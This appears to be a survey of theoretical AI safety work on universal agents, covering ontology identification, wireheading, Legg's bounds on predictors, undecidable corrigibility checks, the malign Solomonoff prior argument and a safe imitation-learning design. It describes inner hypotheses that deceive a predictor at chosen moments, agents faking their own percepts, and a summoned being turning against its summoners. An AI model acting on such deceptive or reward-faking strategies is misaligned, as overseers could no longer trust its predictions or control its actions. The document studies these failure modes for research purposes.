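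AIXI-atomic fails because the real world does not consist of classical atoms. No hypothesis in its class directly describes the results of the quantum experiments it observes. The simplest one that fits is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and nobody knows what it would do in our universe.

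Adding quantum hypotheses to the class does not help if the utility function still counts only type-6 objects. Suppose quantum hypotheses have 99.9999 per cent of the weight. Under them, action A fills a warehouse with diamonds and action B makes none, but neither outcome contains type-6 objects, so the utility function returns 0 for both. Under the remaining hypotheses, which describe a giant computer made of atoms, B leads to one more diamond than A. The expected utility of B is therefore higher by 0.000001, and the agent chooses B. A utility function that returns the same number for every quantum universe leads to the same behaviour as a prior that gives all of them probability zero.

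Today's designers know about quantum mechanics, but physical theory may change again. The article predicts that the difficulty will arise much sooner in a practical system, when the learner finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The agent can't simply ask its programmers what they meant, because it first has to find them in its new model.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to automate the translation of an agent's goal from an old model of the world to a new one. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its model and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate the goal.

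De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one and $U$ a utility function on the states of $O_0$. The method looks for a map $\phi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and sets the new state's utility to the average of $U$ over that distribution. To find $\phi$, a search program adjusts it together with a map in the other direction to minimise the error when each model stands in for the other. The program measures this error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, in the predicted effects of actions and in the predicted percepts.

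In de Blanc's test, an agent believed that its corridor had four cells, then discovered that it had five. The agent could see whether it was at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal was to stand at the right end. The second column of the table gives the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc didn't test, standing in the second cell from the left.

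| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the intuitive answer when the goal is to be at the right end, but the agent could see when it was there, so a goal about percepts would have worked as well. When the goal is to be in old cell 2, which looks the same to the agent as old cell 3, the map gives the new middle cell about half the utility, although no designer decided that the goal should mean this. Similarly, a diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to settle whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which depends on what we value as well as on facts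 about chimpanzees.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the complete table of states and transitions for both models, so it can help only someone who can already read the hypotheses.

### What a utility function over histories leaves out

AIXI never has an ontological crisis, because its reward is part of each percept and the set of possible percepts stays the same however much its hypotheses change. The same is true of Wyeth and Hutter's more general agents, whose utility functions assign a number to each history. De Blanc says this approach sidesteps the problem and finds it unsatisfactory, because builders care about changes in the environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

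Suppose someone places either a diamond or an identical-looking glass copy in front of the agent's camera before the agent starts. The agent takes the same actions and receives the same percepts in both cases, so every function of the history gives both the same utility. Soares makes a similar point with an agent that earns reward when its video stream shows smiling human faces. A sufficiently capable agent will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

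A function of histories can refer to the world indirectly. Let $D_\nu(h)$ be the number of diamonds in the environment that hypothesis $\nu$ describes, after the history $h$. The designer could define

$$u(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, D_\nu(h)$$

which is the expected number of diamonds, given everything the agent has done and seen. It assigns a number to each history, so nothing in the formalism forbids it. But to write it down, the designer must define $D_\nu$ for every program in the class, which is the ontology identification problem again. A designer who doesn't look inside the hypotheses can define utility only in terms of what the history contains, such as pictures of diamonds. The event recogniser in the Golden Handcuffs theorem has the same limit, because it too reads only the history.

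### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a utility function of this indirect kind. The agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model's internal states. In place of AIXI's mixture, it uses the single most probable model $q_0$:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, and $u_{q_0}$ assigns a utility to the visible and internal histories together.

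Hibbard wanted to stop agents from using Ring and Orseau's delusion box to fake their percepts. Suppose a reward-maximising agent can expect an average reward of at most 0.8 if the box exists and it doesn't use it. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent does better to use the box once it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the box exists. An agent with a model-based utility function has no such reason to use it. Suppose its model gives a probability of 0.2 that there is a diamond in a drawer. If the agent hangs a photograph of a diamond over the camera, the model attributes the new image to the photograph, so the probability and the utility both stay at 0.2.

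Hibbard showed this in two small examples but didn't prove it for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports the idea in a formal model, where an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on a part of the state that self-delusion doesn't affect.

The designer has to write $u_{q_0}$ before the agent has learned $q_0$. Hibbard proposes writing specifications that the agent matches against structures in whatever model it learns. A specification for a person might include a name, a physical description and photographs. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or continues to search. Hibbard calls these specifications prior assumptions about the environment, and acknowledges that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, no model-based utility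 function is possible.

Hibbard also replaces AIXI's arbitrary programs with Markov decision processes and dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. This makes matching easier because, as *ontology identification* points out, a designer can look for the cause of a picture of a diamond in a causal network, but an arbitrary program may have no part that corresponds to that cause. Restricting the format still doesn't guarantee a match, because the most natural network for the data might simulate some other program, which in turn simulates the environment.

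### Restricting how the system comes about

The argument from construction is older than AI. Engineers who want to prove that software is secure write it in a clean language with simple patterns to make the proof easy. If someone else wrote the program without this aim, proving even minimal facts about it can be extremely hard.

A reader made this argument in the discussion of a LessWrong post by Steven Byrnes (2025), *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* Byrnes was responding to a 2022 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, about inscrutable systems and security against jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules). Byrnes asked what readable alternative Yudkowsky had in mind, and whether its source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it did, the code would be too long for anyone to understand, because the world is complicated.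 If it didn't, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm could be short and clear, but GPT-3, an early large language model, also came from a fairly simple learning algorithm, and its 175 billion learned numbers are what people call inscrutable.

The reader gave the Collatz conjecture as an example of what to avoid. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that this works for every number. A rule this simple could easily turn up inside a system that emerged from training, and a safety proof might then depend on an equally hard question. The reader proposes using only construction methods that never produce such systems.

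Other replies proposed designs between full transparency and full opacity. In one, the agent could learn an enormous number of beliefs, but a known module would store them in a known format, another would update them, and a third would choose actions according to a written utility function. Researchers could then state theorems about the modules without reading all the beliefs.

The boldest suggestion was based on AIXI, which separates prediction from values. According to the reply, most people would accept an opaque world model if they were confident that the values were right. A superintelligent system will understand things we don't, so its world model must contain more than people can read, but its values can be as simple as we like. The hope is to find a similar division inside a trained network and replace the part that holds the values.

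AIXI already has this division, but its objective is readable only because it refers to percepts. If the values concern diamonds, the utility function has to use the quantity $D_\nu$, so someone must be able to read at least part of each hypothesis. Participants in the discussion also raised this difficulty, noting that the world model may lack the things we care about or represent them slightly differently than we do.

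Correct values can also lead to bad behaviour when the world model is wrong. One participant imagined an AI that has the goal of making paperclips and believes that everything it sees is a simulation. If it also believes that the simulators will make real paperclips once it performs some strange act, it will perform the act. An inspector who could read its values perfectly would still have to read its world model to predict this behaviour.

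### Legg's lower bound on the length of a predictor

Critics of this view doubt that a powerful learner can remain readable. Their main mathematical evidence comes from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), in which Shane Legg asked whether any computable predictor can be both simple and similar in power to Solomonoff's uncomputable one.

In Legg's setting, a predictor $p$ is a program that reads any finite string of bits, halts and outputs a guess for the next bit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

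Every predictor fails completely on some sequence. We can construct one by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and after that always repeats the last bit it saw. The first bit of the sequence is then 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, which makes the second bit 0. Continuing this way gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a very simple pattern on which this predictor is always wrong. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant $c$.

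Now let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that learn every computable sequence of complexity $n$ or less. If $p$ is in this set, the sequence it fails on must have a complexity greater than $n$. But that complexity is at most $K(p) + c$. Therefore

$$p \in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) > n - c$$

Legg shows that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must itself contain about $n$ bits, and that about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits are enough. But an individual sequence can be far more complex than a predictor that learns it. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros.

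### What the extra bits contain

The extra bits in Legg's construction encode a single number $h$, which counts the programs of at most $n$ bits that go on printing for ever. The predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits side by side. At step $k$ it waits until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ symbols, then uses one that matches the data. Knowing $h$ lets it stop waiting for programs that have got stuck. No general procedure can calculate $h$, because that would require knowing which programs get stuck. These bits are not knowledge about the world, so the theorem does not show that a powerful predictor must contain a great deal of such knowledge.

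The predictor doesn't need $h$ if every symbol of the sequence can be computed reasonably quickly. Legg describes a short predictor that reads $n$ bits, runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. It learns every sequence for which some program prints the $n$-th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$.

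| Predictor | Length | Sequences it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0 | A few bits | Those that end in zeros for ever |
| Runs each program for $2^{n+1}$ steps | Short and fixed | Those whose $n$-th symbol eventually takes fewer than $2^n$ steps |
| Contains the number $h$ | About $n$ bits | All computable sequences of complexity at most $n$ |

The second predictor is general enough if computable physics produces a robot's percepts without enormous delays. A person can read its code in a few minutes, but after 100 bits the predictor may have to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or roughly $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps in total.

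The lower bound applies again when the predictor must also be fast. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so the sequence that a fast predictor fails on takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor's own guesses. Legg notes that the theorem therefore has a version for measures of complexity that include computing time. In this version, a predictor must contain about $n$ bits if it learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ that is about as fast to compute as its own guesses. This supports the critics more than the original theorem does, because real predictors have roughly the same resources as the processes around them, or far fewer.

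Legg's theorem puts a lower limit on a predictor's length, but a long program can still be readable if it is well organised. In another online discussion, a participant cited the theorem as a reason to doubt that a powerful model could be easy to interpret. Someone replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they can look up one article at a time.

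### When a predictor's power becomes unprovable

Legg also proved that, for any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "$p \in P_n$", there is a number $m$ such that the system cannot prove any true statement of this form with $n > m$.

The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any number $n$, a program can search all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor belongs to $P_n$, and output that predictor if it finds one. The program must contain $n$ and the rules of the formal system. Suppose the rules and all other constants take 900 bits (an illustrative figure). When $n = 1{,}000$, storing it adds fewer than 20 bits, so the program has fewer than 920. But the shortest description of any predictor in $P_{1000}$ is about 1,000 bits long. If the search succeeded, the program would be a shorter description, which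 is impossible. So the search never finds a proof. Legg estimates that $m$ is of the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine.

Legg concludes that we can't use mathematics to discover extremely powerful prediction algorithms, and that the same applies to reinforcement learners, because they have to predict their rewards. This rules out a guarantee that a computable agent will learn every environment up to a high level of complexity. It doesn't rule out proofs of weaker claims. Legg himself proves that the predictor that runs each program for $2^{n+1}$ steps learns a huge class of sequences. The theorem also doesn't concern safety, since a designer who doesn't know how well a program predicts can sometimes still prove that it never sends the unlock command. Nor does it affect the theorems about AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

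### Short learners that turn into noise

Wyeth combines Legg's result with other evidence in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay he labels intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support. He expects there to be a fairly short algorithm for intelligence. But such an algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise, so being short at the start might contribute little to safety.

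One of Wyeth's reasons is that neural networks have fairly simple training algorithms but complicated trained weights. Another is that the shortest possible description of something looks random, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it. To the extent that understanding is compression, an agent that understands the world deeply would store its knowledge in a form that looks like white noise to an observer. He also mentions Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm that solves them there is a faster one.

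The compression argument depends on what tools the reader has. A compressed encyclopedia looks like noise in a text editor, but anyone with the right program can expand it and look up an article. Wyeth acknowledges that what looks like noise from outside is executable on the right machine. In practice, people would need a program that expands it into something they could understand, and the theory of compression does not guarantee that they would have one.

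Wyeth thinks safety may still be possible, but that it has to be designed into the algorithm, which should optimise something that is safe to optimise. He thinks a complicated algorithm with the same target may be about as safe as a simple one, though deeper understanding would help designers choose the target well. This is close to Kosoy's position that proofs can cover learners nobody can read. However, Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence would develop internal goals that differ from the official target, and an inspector who couldn't read the grown system might not notice. A commenter on the essay thought that understanding an algorithm could at least help people block particular failures, but pointed out that a safe system has to block all of them.

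### What undecidability rules out

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no automatic checker can determine, for every program, whether it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. A designer who can't read a program therefore can't rely on such a checker instead. The proof covers agents that an attacker has modified in arbitrary ways, and it relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts.

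The unlock command shows how such a proof works. For any program $q$, we can build a robot controller that runs one step of $q$ at each time step, keeps the robot still, and sends the unlock command if $q$ ever halts. The controller is safe exactly when $q$ runs for ever. A checker that gave the right answer for every controller could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

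This rules out a single procedure that judges every program correctly, but it does not make any particular program impossible to judge. If $q$ is a loop that obviously never ends, a short proof shows that the controller is safe. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. It then never approves a dangerous program, although it rejects some safe ones. The designer can write programs with the checker in mind, as the argument from construction recommends.

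It is sometimes possible to prove something about a program that nobody has read. If a separate circuit deletes every unlock command before it reaches the door, no program behind the circuit can unlock the door by sending one. Such a proof needs a property that someone can state in terms of the program's output, and "no worker gets hurt" can't be stated that way.

Time limits make checking possible in principle. Nayebi describes a "decidable island" of agents with a finite horizon, whose safety a randomised procedure can certify in polynomial time. Nayebi's own agent also has partly readable values, because it replaces a single reward with five separate utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that the task never outweighs the others. Nayebi bounds the probability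 of a violation even if the agent learns each function imperfectly, but whether the learned functions measure the right things depends on the training data.

Requiring every hypothesis to respond within a fixed time does not make the class checkable over an unlimited future. The controller built around $q$ does only a little work at each step, yet no general procedure can determine whether it will ever send the command. Limiting memory does help, because the machine then has finitely many states and a checker can examine them all. With 20 bits of memory and four possible percepts, there are about 4.2 million combinations of state and percept. With 1,000 bits there are about $10^{301}$ states, too many to check one by one, and a model of a warehouse needs far more than 1,000 bits. If the designer admits only hypotheses small enough to check in this way, the true environment will almost certainly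 not be among them.

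## Whether a bounded number of errors can include a disaster

A designer who cannot check every hypothesis can still rely on the learning theorems, which limit a mixture's total error even if nobody has read the hypotheses in it. People who trust these theorems and people who want readable hypotheses both accept this limit, but they disagree about how useful it is. The limit applies to the total error over all time and does not restrict when errors happen, so one error at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a disaster.

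### One error at a chosen step

Suppose the true environment $\mu$ has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, so that the mixture's total expected error is at most 69.3 nats. A false hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-80}$, which is $2^{20}$ times as much. It predicts exactly what $\mu$ predicts until step $n$, where it rules out the percept that $\mu$ produces. Assume that the data have refuted all other hypotheses by then. Their predictions agree before step $n$, so the ratio of their weights stays at $2^{20}$. At step $n$, the mixture gives the true percept a probability of

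$$\frac{1}{1+2^{20}} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The error is $\ln(1+2^{20})$, or about 13.9 nats. The false hypothesis drops to weight zero, and the mixture makes no further errors.

This single error is well within the bound of 69.3 nats. The bound even allows five errors of the same size, if hypotheses with weights of about $1$, $2^{-20}$, $2^{-40}$, $2^{-60}$ and $2^{-80}$ diverged from the truth one after another. The calculation does not depend on $n$, so the error adds the same number of nats at step one hundred as at step one billion. If it happened at step one billion, a tester who watched every earlier step would have seen only perfect predictions.

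For an agent, a factor much smaller than $2^{20}$ can be enough. Suppose the warehouse robot can continue its usual work, which is worth 0.9, or start a new machine. The false hypothesis predicts that the machine will bring a reward of 1 forever, but in truth it will burn down the warehouse and end all rewards. The robot starts the machine if the false hypothesis has more than 90 per cent of the weight, a ratio of 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits. The error when the fire starts is only about 2.3 nats. A false threat like the one in a dogmatic prior adds no error, because the agent never takes the action that would test it.

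These examples depend on such a hypothesis existing. The simplest attempt to build one fails, because a program that contains $\mu$, a switching time and a different continuation is longer than $\mu$ alone and so has less weight. To have $2^{20}$ times the weight of $\mu$, the false hypothesis must be about 20 bits shorter, yet still reproduce the same percepts until it diverges at a damaging moment. The dispute is about whether short programs can do this.

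### Christiano's argument that the prior is malign

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a bounded number of errors can include a disaster. He called the universal prior malign because he thought that reasoners inside some of its programs would control part of its predictions and use them for their own ends. Mark Xu works out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

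The prior counts a program's length and ignores its running time, so the shortest program for a task may take a very roundabout route. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type one command that runs ordinary Python, then put the real program in quotation marks. If the new language had any safety features, this program would bypass them.

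Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a certain person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room, a second might simulate the whole Earth, and a third might simulate the universe from its beginning. The third could be shorter than the second, because the early universe may be easier to describe than the Earth. But it also has to specify where the person's keyboard is in the simulated universe, which could take many bits. A fourth program might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours and print what the person types.

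Xu argues that a short program can specify such inhabitants. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, has a very short description and can produce complicated patterns. If evolution is a common result of simple laws, some universes of this kind will contain beings with preferences, and these beings may spread until they control much of their universe. The program describes only the laws, the starting pattern and an output channel, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals.

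The beings discover that their universe has simple laws, so they know that a short program computes it and that this program has weight in the universal prior. They then look for output channels that they can control and that are easy to specify. For example, Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control the output by moving iron. This program is long, so it would have little weight, but beings who wanted influence would search for a channel that is easier to specify.

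They also look for places where someone uses the prior to make important decisions. To gain influence there, they have to print the data that the predictor there has already seen, so they simulate it and copy its percepts. They copy accurately for as long as accuracy preserves their weight. When a decision they care about comes up, such as which program to write and run next, they print something false that steers the decision their way.

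The beings don't need to predict well everywhere. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine that gives the beings a large weight, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Beings who ignore all other universes and decisions can concentrate their output by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, a gain of 30 to 40 bits that people in this debate call an anthropic update.

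Xu also estimates the length of the whole program. The shortest known Game of Life programs take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. An 8-by-8 starting pattern takes 8 bytes, and a rule for reading the output takes perhaps 2, so the total with the 6-byte program is about 16 bytes. Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes and compares it with the roughly one million bytes of observations that a predictor would have received before any important decision.

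These figures are very loose. The 6-byte program is short because of the language it is written in, and Xu defends that choice of language by arguing that the beings can choose which predictors to target. Nobody has shown that a pattern of 64 cells leads to intelligent life. The comparison with a million bytes also supports the argument less than it seems to, because honest programs can explain those bytes too, and the malign program must be short relative to the best honest one.

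### Objections to the argument

The switching-time objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because it must also specify when to switch. Xu answers that the program contains simple laws of physics and the beings work out for themselves when to lie, so the lie adds nothing to the program's length.

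Another doubt is whether the beings would have enough reason to try. To find out where people use the prior, they have to simulate other universes, which takes computing power they could use for things they value. Xu replies that they would need to do much of this work only once and could use the results for many targets, and that some universes may have far more computing power than ours. Beings with opposite aims might also cancel each other's influence. Xu suggests that if a hundred civilisations compete to influence the same decision, each could try with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the gains. This requires them to coordinate without communicating, and Xu warns that it leads to "much weirdness".

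Using a speed prior might help because it gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A program that simulates a universe in which life must evolve before it can make predictions runs for a very long time. Xu considers this a partial remedy, since the beings in some universe might still be fast enough. A designer could also use precise historical data to choose the universal machine, so that the beings would have to simulate our history in detail to learn which machine to target. This fails if some of them can do so with little computation.

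In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why, in April 2025, he partly gave up his long-held view that a correct method of reasoning could not be open to this kind of attack. He had reasoned that if the evidence really suggests we live in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too. He calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. He had believed that a program for Adversaria had no advantage, because it also had to specify which planet in Predictoria to simulate.

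Wyeth now thinks that Adversaria has an advantage there. Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in expectation that it runs on a computer somebody made. Its prior allows for percepts that come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the sensors are at a computer on an inhabited planet. The simulators care only about decision makers, so most of this information follows from their motives in the hypothesis that describes them. He isn't sure whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria's physics.

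Wyeth also notes that the argument requires Adversaria to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. These beings may have to coordinate with rivals. Predictoria has to be computable, and the predictor has to be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth compares the argument to the idea that a conscious being should believe in a creator who takes a personal interest in it. He sees no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

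Adversaria gains little by running many simulations. If it runs a trillion copies of Predictoria, a program that prints one copy's percepts has to specify which copy, which takes about 40 bits. Each copy therefore has about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have, so all the copies together have about the same weight as a single simulation.

The simulators' influence also weakens over time, though slowly. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments eventually become rare. Each time one passes without interference, the hypothesis that predicted interference there loses weight. Wyeth concludes that the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but the possibility of interference could influence it for many years, especially around important decisions.

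### The difference in bits

All these objections concern one number. Let $w_m$ be the combined prior weight of the malign hypotheses that agree on a particular lie, and define

$$\Delta = \log_2 \frac{w_m}{w_\mu}$$

$\Delta$ (delta) is the malign hypotheses' advantage in bits over the true one. As long as they make the same predictions as the true hypothesis, the data cannot change $\Delta$. The table shows what happens when they make a false prediction, assuming that no other hypotheses remain and that they assign the true percept probability zero.

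| $\Delta$, in bits | Probability that the mixture gives to the lie | Error when the true percept arrives, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | About one in a million | 0.000001 |
| −3 | 11 per cent | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50 per cent | 0.69 |
| 3 | 89 per cent | 2.2 |
| 20 | 99.9999 per cent | 13.9 |

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that $\Delta$ is negative. They consider a predictor that imitates people, and observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced learner should imitate well. A low total error doesn't prove that the imitator won't take control, because taking control could be the one bad prediction, so they also have to show that malign hypotheses lack weight.

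Cohen and Hutter argue by comparing two explanations of the data. In one, simulated beings choose an important and exploitable world at random and broadcast what happens there. In the other, the data come directly from an important and exploitable world chosen at random. The second explanation uses the same probabilities and leaves out the beings, so they consider it much simpler. Both explanations have to pick out the Earth among all such worlds, and then the place on Earth where the data originate. The right place is no more probable under the first explanation than under the second, so this requirement does not favour either explanation.

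What remains can be put in numbers. Suppose it takes $N$ bits to describe the important worlds directly, and $M$ bits to describe the beings' universe and its output channel. Let $f$ be the fraction of their output that the beings spend on such broadcasts. Then, roughly,

$$\Delta \approx N - M - \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

With Xu's 16 bytes, $M$ is 128. If $f$ is one in a thousand, it adds about 10 bits, so $\Delta$ is positive when $N$ exceeds 138, but nobody knows $N$. The word "important" is short in English, but a program has to spell out its meaning, which the beings already understand. In an online debate with Cohen, Christiano also argued that the beings would look for a better option than choosing worlds at random. Xu's range for the length of the malign program is 80 to 8,000 bits, so the uncertainty in $M$ alone is hundreds of times larger than the 20 bits that separate a negligible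 chance of a lie from an even one.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that intelligence alone would lead beings to attempt any of this, because the beings would have to ignore the resources required and the fact that they could never check whether it had worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the malign explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own world and conclude that someone has been feeding us a lifetime of observations. Wyeth's account of his change of mind contains a possible answer. We know that reasoners run on brains or computers, so we don't need simulators to explain why our observations come from such a place, but this knowledge isn't built into Solomonoff's predictor.

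### An argument that doesn't need the universal prior

The trouble may not come only from the odd way the universal prior measures simplicity, so choosing another prior may not remove it. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a predictor that faces a pivotal decision and reasons in ordinary terms. A simulation that contains only the predictor and its observations takes few resources to run, so there may be many of them, and the predictor concludes that it is probably in one. The simulators may want predictors in real universes to follow the same reasoning, because the simulators can then influence real decisions using few resources. Matolcsi thinks Solomonoff's theory contributes little to Christiano's argument.

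Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion in a review of Xu's essay, a story about a godlike being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The being understands the world's laws but wonders why it is this particular being and not, for example, a milkmaid. It decides the best explanation is a simulation whose makers chose its point of view, and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards. According to Kosoy, the story requires a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power, and hypotheses that directly predict the agent's own percepts. Any powerful learner needs the first two, so Kosoy thinks a robust defence has to change the third. Kosoy expects the problem to threaten neural networks and speed priors as well.

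A reader of the review suggested that an AI should stop and ask its supervisor whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that it would stop constantly if it did so at every small conflict. If it tolerates small conflicts, it may miss the one between the malign hypotheses and the true one, which can look small when the malign hypotheses are much more probable.

People still disagree about this. The forum index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. According to the title of one, the prior is malign but this isn't a big deal. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, a reader defended a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, on the grounds that its total error is bounded. Another replied that programs with goals of their own also have a low total error and can choose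 when to make their mistakes, and offered perhaps $400 for a proof that error bounds exclude them. The worked case with 13.9 nats shows that such a proof can't rest on error bounds alone. Someone would also have to bound $\Delta$, or find a design that stays safe when $\Delta$ is large. Golden Handcuffs is such a design, but we can infer little from its safety bound about an agent that is supposed to imitate a person.

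### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that can remain safe even when malign hypotheses outweigh the true one. The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about a human demonstrator's policy.

1. It keeps only the plausible hypotheses, by the same rule, with a threshold $\alpha$, that the harm guardrail of Bengio and colleagues later used.
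2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives to the demonstrator choosing that action.
3. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose that three hypotheses about a warehouse worker pass the first test. The third is malign and has copied the worker until now.

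| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Malign hypothesis | Imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long corridor | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Take the short corridor | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unlock the side door | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The imitator has a 20 per cent chance of acting alone and an 80 per cent chance of asking. It cannot unlock the door alone as long as one of the other hypotheses remains in the set, even if the malign hypothesis has 99.9999 per cent of the weight. The malign hypothesis can only make the imitator ask, and the worker's answer then counts as evidence against that hypothesis. Only the demonstrator's choices change the weights, so the imitator doesn't become more confident by observing its own actions.

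The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to stay in the set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there for ever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. As long as it stays, the imitator's probability of choosing an action itself is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking that action, so the imitator cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

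The number of queries limits how much more likely the imitator can make an event that the demonstrator would cause only rarely. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses the action, which adds to the chance that the imitator would have picked the same action itself. If the probability of asking at some step is $\theta$, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be with the demonstrator in control. These factors multiply over the steps, so if the query probabilities in every possible history added up to no more than 5, an event could become at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. An event with a probability of one in a billion would stay below one in six million. This holds only if the environment reacts in the same way whoever chose the action.

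Cohen and colleagues cannot bound the sum of the query probabilities, but they bound the expected sum of their cubes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

$|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The theorem on rare events follows from this bound. It limits the probability of an event under the imitator, and this limit shrinks to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, but only about as fast as a power of a logarithm.

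They tried the imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three demanding clients. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the employee. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching the client's tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. The imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

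The theorems are far weaker than this result. With the experiment's $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, the bound on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The theorem on rare events guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1 per cent only if the demonstrator would cause it with a probability below about $e^{-3 \times 10^{20}}$. In practice, the theorem protects only against things the demonstrator never does. The experiment also contained no malign hypotheses, because every hypothesis was a simple table of probabilities.

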